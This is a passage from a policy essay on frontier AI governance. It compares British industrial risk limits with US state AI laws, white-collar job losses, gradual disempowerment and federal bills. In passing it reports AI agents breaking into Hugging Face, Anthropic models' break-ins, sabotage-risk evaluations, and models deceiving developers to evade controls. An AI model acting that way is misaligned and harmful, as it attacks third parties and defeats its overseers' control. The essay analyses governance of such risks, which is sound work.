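| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep it there |

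HSE sets a separate limit for disasters. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more often than once in 5,000 years.

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. Workers receive wages and training, and they have at least some choice about the job. People who live near the plant may get nothing from it, so the operator has less excuse for putting them in danger.

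A risk below the upper limit is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it to the point where the cost of any further step would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test goes back to an English court ruling of 1949. Suppose a new valve would cost £300,000 and prevent harm worth £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but under the British rule the operator would probably have to install it, because the cost does not grossly exceed the benefit. The operator also has to justify leaving a precaution out, so a regulator does not have to prove that an accident is coming.

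The decision still involves a value judgement. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that society balances safety against the benefits it would have to give up for it, and may also want to control risks it considers unfair. HSE struck that balance when it set the numbers. Its inspectors then judge individual cases, as *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* sets out.

HSE also consulted people before it settled on the framework. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that it received more than 150 responses, many of which combined the views of several interested parties, and that most were favourable. The consultation was much narrower than a public vote, and the people who answer such consultations are seldom typical of those at risk. But anyone could read the proposed criteria and object to them.

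Some engineers who use the system criticise it. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry applies the targets. When a target is published, analysts can easily start working towards a result below it. The same limits also do not suit every hazard. When HSE revised its nuclear guidance, it noted that other industries were adopting the approach but not necessarily the same limits, since people accept some risks more readily than others.

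### What AI companies' thresholds leave out

Frontier developers also have thresholds, but most are based on what a model can do, not how likely it is to hurt anyone. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons, for instance, concerns how much a model helps a novice. OpenAI both sets the limit and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the British system, an operator also assesses its own plant, but the regulator publishes the limits and can reject the assessment.

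California's legal definition of a catastrophe uses a figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, similar to the one in HSE's limit for disasters, but the law sets no annual probability above which the risk of a catastrophe is too high. A developer that estimated the chance at 1 in 50, or at 1 in 50,000, could not learn from the law whether that risk was tolerable.

Expert opinion can be vague in the same way. METR carefully judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible", but nobody could place that judgement in HSE's table, because one reader might take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 1,000,000.

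There is a good reason for leaving the numbers out. At the 95% confidence level, it would take about 15,000 years without a disaster to show from the record alone that the annual risk was below 1 in 5,000. Engineers get round this by measuring how often valves, pumps and alarms fail and combining the results to estimate the risk of a disaster. Nobody has comparable rates for how often an AI agent will look for a way out of its test, and a precise number based on guesses might do more harm than an openly imprecise description.

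The duty to keep reducing risk needs much less precision, and the British categories are meant to apply even to risks that nobody can quantify. Without knowing how likely the Hugging Face break-in was, a regulator applying the British rule could have asked OpenAI to show that running its monitors on those tests would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. That would have been difficult to show because OpenAI had already built the monitors.

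The British rule also makes it harder for a company to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to careless rivals. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some safeguards depend on what their competitors do. A chemical company could not normally excuse a missing alarm by pointing to a worse plant, because inspectors treat good practice as the starting point. The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, because one regulator oversees all chemical plants in Britain, while frontier developers compete across borders. That difference supports setting a common limit, but it does not show that the risk is tolerable without one.

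### Who was satisfied in 2026

Nobody with authority over frontier AI has announced a limit on what counts as tolerable, so the judgment depends on what various groups have said and done.

The White House has been the most prominent defender of light regulation. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation for frontier developers in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can often bear the cost of a new law more easily than a small rival. But rejecting Amodei's remedy doesn't imply that Sacks thinks present results are good, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic in June did not suggest that it was satisfied.

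Several company heads have been openly dissatisfied. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. All four could slow their own companies now, so their commitment to a slowdown is open to question. The most charitable explanation is that each fears losing ground to the others and wants someone to hold all of them back at once. On that reading, their call is a complaint about governance from people policymakers depend on.

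Earlier, on 28 July, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The letter is more persuasive because the signatories know the work from the inside and many of them presumably gain financially when their companies grow. But they chose to sign, so their views may not be typical of AI company employees, and the significance of 1,100 signatures depends on how many employees there are. They were also asking for protection against what may come next, so they could still think the results so far have been tolerable.

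Legislators in California, New York and Illinois were dissatisfied enough with voluntary promises to pass laws. Congress has passed no comparable law, but that does not show it is satisfied, because its inaction could also result from deadlock. As Lindblom noted, many participants in American politics can block a change that none of them could bring about alone.

The public's view matters most if the condition concerns everyone the policy affects, but it is easy to measure badly. If a poll asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, someone who finds the present harm intolerable would say yes, but so would someone who is content with the results so far and nervous about next year's models. To test Dror's condition, a poll would have to describe the harms and benefits so far and ask whether people would accept those harms for the sake of the benefits. Dror seems to have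 seen the difficulty. In 1970 he recommended systematic opinion polling through computer consoles in people's homes, but he also wanted television programmes to analyse controversial issues.

Nine states have sued OpenAI over alleged harm to users. The lawsuits are indirect evidence of public opinion, because voters elect the attorney general in most American states. Even an attorney general who sues for publicity has little to gain from a complaint that voters do not share.

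These positions lead to different verdicts. On the dependence reading, present governance looked satisfactory in 2024 but looks doubtful now, because leading developers and many of their staff want something different. On the other reading, it already fails for the families who are suing, but setting a tolerability limit would require deciding how heavily their dissatisfaction should weigh against the benefits to hundreds of millions of users.

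### What the judges can see

People's satisfaction is much weaker evidence when they do not know what has happened. In two of the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. If someone had surveyed them a week before Anthropic contacted them, they would have had no complaints about frontier AI's effect on their security.

The secrecy of the federal testing framework makes the same problem worse. Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even while many details remain confidential. The public has to trust that officials have set a sensible limit without knowing what it is.

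The reasons for classifying the tests do not apply to a statement of how much risk the government will tolerate. Knowing HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 would not help someone attack a refinery. Officials could keep the tests secret and still publish the level of risk they consider too high, which would at least give critics a stated limit to challenge.

Lindblom's theory depends on this kind of openness more than he emphasised. He thought much of the useful knowledge in politics comes from partisan analysis, in which each side looks for evidence that will persuade its opponents or the undecided. This can work well even if everyone is biased. But if only the companies and a few officials have the evidence, the other side has to argue from suspicion, and the officials lose the benefit of having their reasoning checked.

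People inside the companies can fill part of the gap if they are free to talk to outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

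The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the relevant messages and policies are inside OpenAI. The accounts may not fully conflict. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, including details that would help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards, and a researcher could break a sensible rule while trying to do useful safety work. It would be unfair to treat the dismissals as proof that OpenAI was hiding a danger.

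The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who was right. An evaluator such as METR learns much of what it knows from the staff of the company it examines. If staff are unsure which conversations could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less. California's protection for employees who warn the authorities may not cover an ordinary conversation with a researcher at METR, which is not a public authority. A clear rule about what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the work begins, would protect the company's secrets and give the evaluator a better idea of what it had not been told.

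## Harms that are widely spread or slow to appear

People can complain only about harm they notice and can blame on somebody. Dror's condition depends on whether people are satisfied with the results. That test works reasonably well when a factory poisons its neighbours' drinking water, but badly for some of the harms people fear from AI, because everyone concerned could be content while the damage grows.

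### Diffuse, deferred and irreversible harm

Diffuse harms affect many people slightly, so no one loses enough to complain effectively. If AI-assisted fraud cost 100 million people $20 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but few victims would spend an afternoon on the phone with their bank over $20.

Deferred harm appears long after the decision that caused it. A company that gives its junior analysts' work to AI models saves money this year. It may run short of experienced analysts in ten or fifteen years, when the managers who made the decision have probably moved on.

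Some harms are irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone finds a year later that the model can help make a biological weapon, even loud and accurate complaints would come too late to undo the release.

The same harm can have all of these features. Burning coal has warmed the climate, which does a small amount of harm to each of billions of people. The harm appears decades after the burning and will continue for centuries. For most of the time it was building up, customers were happy with their electricity.

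### From harm to a political response

Before dissatisfaction can change a policy, people have to notice the harm, trace its cause and organise, and a politician needs a reason to act.

Lindblom's churchmen noticed the effect of the highways because they could count the people in the pews. It is much harder to notice something that never happened, such as a job that a company didn't advertise. Statistics do not always help. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out that standard data can miss jobs that new technologies create, so people may overlook gains as well as losses.

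Tracing a harm to its cause can take decades. Smokers with lung cancer knew that they were ill, but the disease came long after the first cigarette and some non-smokers had it too, which let tobacco companies spread doubt about the cause. California's official report on frontier AI policy concluded from this that transparency is not enough, because companies can distort what the public understands even when the evidence is available. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes this conclusion with approval. Even when nobody lies, researchers may disagree for years if several possible causes appear at the same time.

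The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. Suppose a $10 million campaign would win back the whole $2 billion. The victims as a group would get back 200 times what the campaign cost. But each victim gets $20 back if the campaign succeeds, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's contribution hardly affects its chances. Most people will therefore leave it to others. A single company that stood to lose the $2 billion would readily spend $10 million on lobbyists.

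There is more protest than Olson's theory predicts. Millions of people give money to environmental groups, and in a class action one law firm can sue on behalf of everyone harmed in return for a share of the winnings. But a class action helps only when somebody already knows about the harm and knows whom to sue.

Politicians who act early face the drawbacks early, while the benefits may come under a successor. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), a study of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, the political scientist Alan Jacobs found that governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades away. They are more likely to do so when they feel safe from losing the next election, when they expect large long-term benefits, and when institutions help them overcome opposition from the organised groups that would pay.

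AI policy partly supports his view. California and New York passed laws to prevent catastrophes that had not happened, so politicians evidently don't need to wait for victims. But a biological attack is easy to picture and would happen on a particular day, whereas hardly anyone would fight an election over a slow harm such as a bank's shortage of analysts in 2040.

### What the statutes count

SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is about catastrophic risk, and its definition has three parts. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of these things:

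- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A loss of $2 billion is twice the financial threshold, but whether it counts depends on how people lose the money.

| How 100 million people lose $20 each | A single incident? | Conduct on the list? | Within the definition? |
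|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised model empties their accounts in one cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised model commits small thefts over several months | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Many separate criminals direct models to commit small frauds | Probably not | Probably not, since people are in charge | Probably not |
| Shops use models to set prices and charge everyone a little more | No | No | No |

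The law defines property to include intangible property, but it doesn't define "incident." A court could treat several months of linked thefts as one incident or as 100 million.

A lawyer might argue that "a single incident" applies only to property damage, so 51 separate deaths would meet the definition. This reading seems strained because the list of dangerous conduct is attached to the same phrase, so deaths would then count whatever the model had done. On the more natural reading, the deaths must also come from a single incident. The suicides in the lawsuits against OpenAI would then probably fall outside the definition however many there were, since each followed separate conversations.

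Legislators may have had good reasons for this. Fraud remains a crime, consumer and competition law still apply, and a safety framework that had to address every small loss might do so poorly. But as a result, a state could go for years without a catastrophe in the legal sense while any amount of thinly spread harm built up.

Other states have copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois's version, which takes effect in January 2027, is "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers, but it does not have to do so for the definition of catastrophic risk.

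European law covers more harms. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in part by the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, includes effects on "the society as a whole" and sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses. A provider might therefore have to consider a wave of $20 frauds if its model's advanced capabilities made them possible.

However, reporting still depends on incidents. Under European rules, providers should consider gradual harm in advance, but no single event marks the point at which it becomes serious, so it's unclear when anyone would have to report it.

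### The missing white-collar jobs

A report of November 2026 gives a real example of harm that its victims may not notice. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, wrote it with RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI and is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the findings. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

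The researchers say that companies are not laying off these 1.5 million workers, who are instead "not being hired in the first place". Unlike most people who lose a job to a machine, a graduate whom a bank would have hired in 2019 doesn't know why she has no offer. She may well find work elsewhere, so 1.5 million missing jobs do not mean 1.5 million unemployed people. If she does, her loss is the difference between her career and the better one she would have had. If that difference came to $5,000 a year for each missing job, the total would be $7.5 billion a year, and no part of it would meet SB 53's definition.

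The number depends heavily on the baseline. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, estimates a shortfall twice as large by extending the 2015–2019 trend for a somewhat different group of industries. Those were good years for hiring, whereas the longer period includes the 2008 financial crisis. Levanon assumes that employment would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, and lowering that rate to 1.6% would reduce the estimate of three million by nearly 700,000. Both estimates point to a real shortfall, but its size is sensitive to such assumptions because jobs that never existed can't be counted.

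It is harder still to say how much of the shortfall AI caused. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes a decline that began without AI, when companies realised in 2023 that they had hired too many people and learned to manage with fewer. It says they now see AI, or expect to see it, as a way to cut further. Levanon doubts that over-hiring explains much, because the information industry, the closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of his gap, and the gap has been widening when the effects of a temporary correction should have faded.

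The report's best evidence of harm from AI is the drop in entry-level job openings. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. But the same industries also took up remote work, which might explain the drop instead.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the effects of generative AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found that the occupations most exposed to generative AI are largely the ones best suited to working from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). When analysed separately, each kind of exposure seems to explain the decline in junior hiring. A large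 increase in either (two standard deviations) goes with a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When both were included in one analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Remote work is a plausible cause because beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance. McKinsey also cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to it. But Lambert and Schindler's findings do not rule out strong effects of AI on employment. They compared the hiring of juniors with that of seniors, so they would not detect AI's effect on a company that hired fewer of both. Their data also stop in 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026.

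The report's sponsors have mixed interests. RAISE US exists to deal with job losses from AI, which gives it a reason to find them, but its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. The report's subtitle is also worded more confidently than its caveats. As the Burning Glass Institute lists it, the subtitle begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

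It would be a mistake to count all 1.5 million lost jobs against AI governance, or to count none of them. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the scale of AI job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. This is sensible because help with retraining is useful whatever the reason someone lost their job. Restricting AI to save these jobs would require much better evidence about what caused the losses.

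### How small harms could add up

A few million missing jobs would be a serious problem, but an economy can recover from it. Some researchers think gradual change could end in something much worse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because companies need workers and governments need the taxes workers pay. If AI does most of the work, this need for people disappears. Deliberate control then weakens too, because a strike has little force when AI can replace the strikers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grow richer this way can also influence politics and public opinion, making the process harder to stop. People might eventually lose any real say over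 their future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

In the milder version of this scenario, the economy grows quickly and people live well on investments or state benefits, so they don't notice that they are losing influence. Wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, but in this scenario the share gradually falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which would speed up the change before AI can do the work. A company that cancels its graduate scheme because it expects next year's models to do the work is doing roughly this.

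People can have political influence without doing paid work, however. Retired people do little of it, yet few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, so their influence doesn't show what would happen in a country that needs hardly any. Oil states come closest to that situation, and the evidence from them is mixed. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one (though it still needs its workers and taxes them heavily). The argument makes disempowerment plausible if AI replaces most human labour, but it doesn't establish how likely that is or how long existing democracies could resist.

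*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, could build up past a critical threshold and lead to an existential catastrophe. This differs from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of such a catastrophe as a single decisive event. In the paper's "perfect storm" scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations together weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived.

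Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage every year and society repairs a fixed share of the existing damage. In the long run the damage levels off at

yearly damage ÷ share repaired each year.

If society repairs half of the damage each year, the total never exceeds 20. If it repairs a tenth, the total approaches 100 and would pass a collapse threshold of 60 in the ninth year. After three years the totals are only 17.5 and 27, so a safe society and one heading for collapse might have similar early records. Nobody knows the real numbers, or whether such a threshold exists. That is a weakness in Kasirzadeh's argument, because almost any social problem could be counted as contributing to a collapse that hasn't happened.

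In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, he says, but in these scenarios society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He also criticises both for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

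Recent events partly support Jedlička. Nine states have sued OpenAI, three have passed frontier AI laws, and more than 1,100 people at AI companies have asked for a way to slow development. Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, but they expect economic pressure to weaken it, since companies that keep humans in charge will fall behind those that don't. The dispute is about whether resistance will be strong enough and early enough. The lawsuits concern identifiable victims, so they are weak evidence that people would resist a loss that nobody can point to. Jedlička also thinks that people's expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

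### When the absence of harm should count

One objection to this is that no policy could pass if visible harm counts against it and the absence of visible harm never counts in its favour.

The absence of visible harm should count in a policy's favor to the extent that people would have noticed the harm if it existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious hidden harm, and a search finds nothing. If the search had an 80% chance of finding such a harm, the probability that it exists drops to about 17%. If the search had only a 10% chance, it drops to about 47%. A policy can therefore pass, but only if somebody has looked properly. By this standard, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is decent evidence about break-ins by its models, but hardly any evidence about effects on jobs.

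To search properly for slow harms, a government would need to decide before the data arrive what to measure, what to compare it with, what result would be bad enough to require action, and when to check. For white-collar jobs, it might track entry-level hiring in occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI. A good result would then count as a success, and neither critics nor defenders could pick a baseline afterwards to get the answer they prefer, whether that is three million missing jobs or none.

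The choice of indicator matters a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that GDP would look excellent during disempowerment, while labour's share of income would fall. Even a well-chosen indicator rarely shows what caused a change. Officials who know they will be judged by it may also learn to improve only the number.

Near-miss reporting is needed for harms that are sudden and irreversible. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes. They have a reason to come forward because NASA is not the aviation regulator, and the regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional breaches that people report promptly.

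SB 53 includes a small step in this direction. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, even if nobody is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same provision. It is doubtful whether the provision would cover the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents' main offence was against a third party. California will keep individual reports confidential and publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. Confidentiality may encourage candour, but it will make it hard for outsiders to learn from particular cases. Near-miss reports also do little for diffuse harm, such as a loss of $20 each for 100 million people, because it has no identifiable near miss to report.

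Lindblom relied on neglected groups to speak up for themselves, which people not yet born cannot do. Some countries have therefore appointed officials to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review how public bodies account for long-term effects and make recommendations. The bodies must publish a response, but they can reject the advice if they have a good reason. Israel created a similar commission in its parliament in 2001 and let it lapse about five years later, and Hungary reduced its independent commissioner to a deputy ombudsman in 2012. These offices depend on the politicians whose short-term thinking they are supposed to correct, and nobody can check whether a commissioner has understood what future people will want. The offices can still make a government explain in public why it has ignored a slow harm. To do that for AI, a commissioner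 would need the right to demand data from developers, which the Welsh commissioner does not have.

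## Whether small steps improve the rules fast enough

The gaps in present governance would matter less if lawmakers were closing them quickly. Dror's first condition requires results to improve at an acceptable rate, and Lindblom replied to his critics that a quick series of small changes can bring about more change than one large reform. American states have been passing frontier AI laws since 2025, which is long enough to give a rough idea of how quickly they act.

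### Four bills in two years

California's legislature passed the first and by far the strictest of these bills, SB 1047, in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down completely. If a violation hurt someone or threatened public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

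Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on better evidence, and said that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

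Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The duty of care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the shutdown requirement were all gone. An Assembly analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed what the last round of amendments had cut that September:

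- the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- the revenue above which a company counts as a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million;
- the Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers;
- contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers;
- a requirement for independent audits from 2030 disappeared.

The higher revenue threshold sits oddly with Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, since it excludes small companies however dangerous their models are. Three industry associations made this point when they opposed the bill, and quoted a warning from Newsom's own experts against thresholds of this kind. (They also wanted lower penalties and time to correct violations, so they were hardly asking for a stricter law.)

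New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the deployment of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to PYMNTS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. She had complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act closer to California's law, which has no such ban on deployment. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

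New York went further than California by keeping a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and giving a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to write rules.

Illinois then became the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

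### What happened to the audit

In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to the evidence checks a developer's safety claims. All four bills required such audits at some stage, so the history of this requirement is a good guide to how the rules have developed.

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from January 2026. CSIS found that legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it that September, although Newsom's experts had recommended third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill also required third-party audits when it was introduced, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped.

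The audit requirement survived in Illinois partly because legislators made concessions. In response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others, they amended the bill to clarify who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect companies' secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Lindblom would have recognised this as ordinary bargaining, and it produced a requirement that two larger states had failed to pass.

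Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

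The Illinois audit is still weaker than the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with the duty of care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has published the right documents and followed its own framework. SB 1047 would also have required companies to write their safety protocols "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. Without such a rule, an auditor may find it hard to say that a company has breached a vaguely worded framework.

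Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from transparency to verification. That seems right, since California doesn't require anyone to check what a company reports about itself.

### Slow progress or repeated retreat

The sequence is mostly a retreat from the bills as their sponsors wrote them, but every step improved on the law in force at the time, because none of the three states weakened a duty that companies already had to meet.

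Dror's condition concerns improvement on present policy, so comparing new rules with the law in force is the better way to measure the rate of improvement. Comparing them with the bills as first proposed probably exaggerates the retreat, since sponsors who expect to lose something in negotiations have a reason to ask for too much. For example, the audit that California dropped would not have started until 2030, two years later than the one Illinois passed.

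However, the advances are smaller than a list of new laws suggests. Anthropic wrote in a letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Such a law changes little at first, but it is valuable because it stops companies from abandoning those practices later. Anthropic also made this argument, warning that competition could tempt companies to "dial back" their safety programmes.

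SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The law allowed this because companies may rewrite their frameworks. So California has made companies disclose their safety practices, but it has not stopped them from weakening those practices.

Some of the cuts also affect how quickly the rules can change. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature, which then has to pass another law. Lindblom's argument for small steps depends on their being quick and easy, and California dropped the quickest way to make them. New York's new office may partly fill this gap.

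### What Congress has in draft

Federal proposals have become more ambitious much faster than state laws have, but none of them has passed.

| Proposal | What it extends | What would be new | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Federally licensed auditors who judge whether safeguards are adequate | Discussion draft, since revised |
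| FRONTIER Act, July | Safety frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits | Licensed assessors, and emergency orders to suspend a model | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| Senate draft, September | State rules on catastrophic risk | A federal duty of care and the power to block a release | Under negotiation when reported, not passed |
| Amodei's plan, November | Risk assessments and outside testing | Power to block risky training, and a waiting period | A company leader's proposal |

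Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of these drafts on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes auditors, licensed by the government's AI testing body, CAISI, who would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. No American law now in force requires anyone outside the company to judge whether the framework is good enough. The draft would not give anyone the power to stop a model.

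Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors, which did include such a power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

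This would have been much better than the order that the Commerce Department improvised in June 2026. The power would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was under way or about to happen, and an official who had just learned of an unexplained break-in might not be able to show that.

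The FRONTIER Act would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed assessor to check continuously whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This is a real standard that companies could not write for themselves, but it is looser than the British rule for industrial hazards, which limits the risk whatever the benefits. If assessors expected a model to cure several diseases, the bill's definition might let them accept a very large risk.

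*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out, however, that the FRONTIER Act dropped all of the June draft's whistleblower protections. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, was more positive, saying in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that the changes should inspire confidence that Congress was "evolving their approach quickly".

Drafts can change quickly without becoming law. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

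In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care and let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. A duty of care was also central to SB 1047, and two years after Newsom vetoed that bill, the idea had returned in a federal draft.

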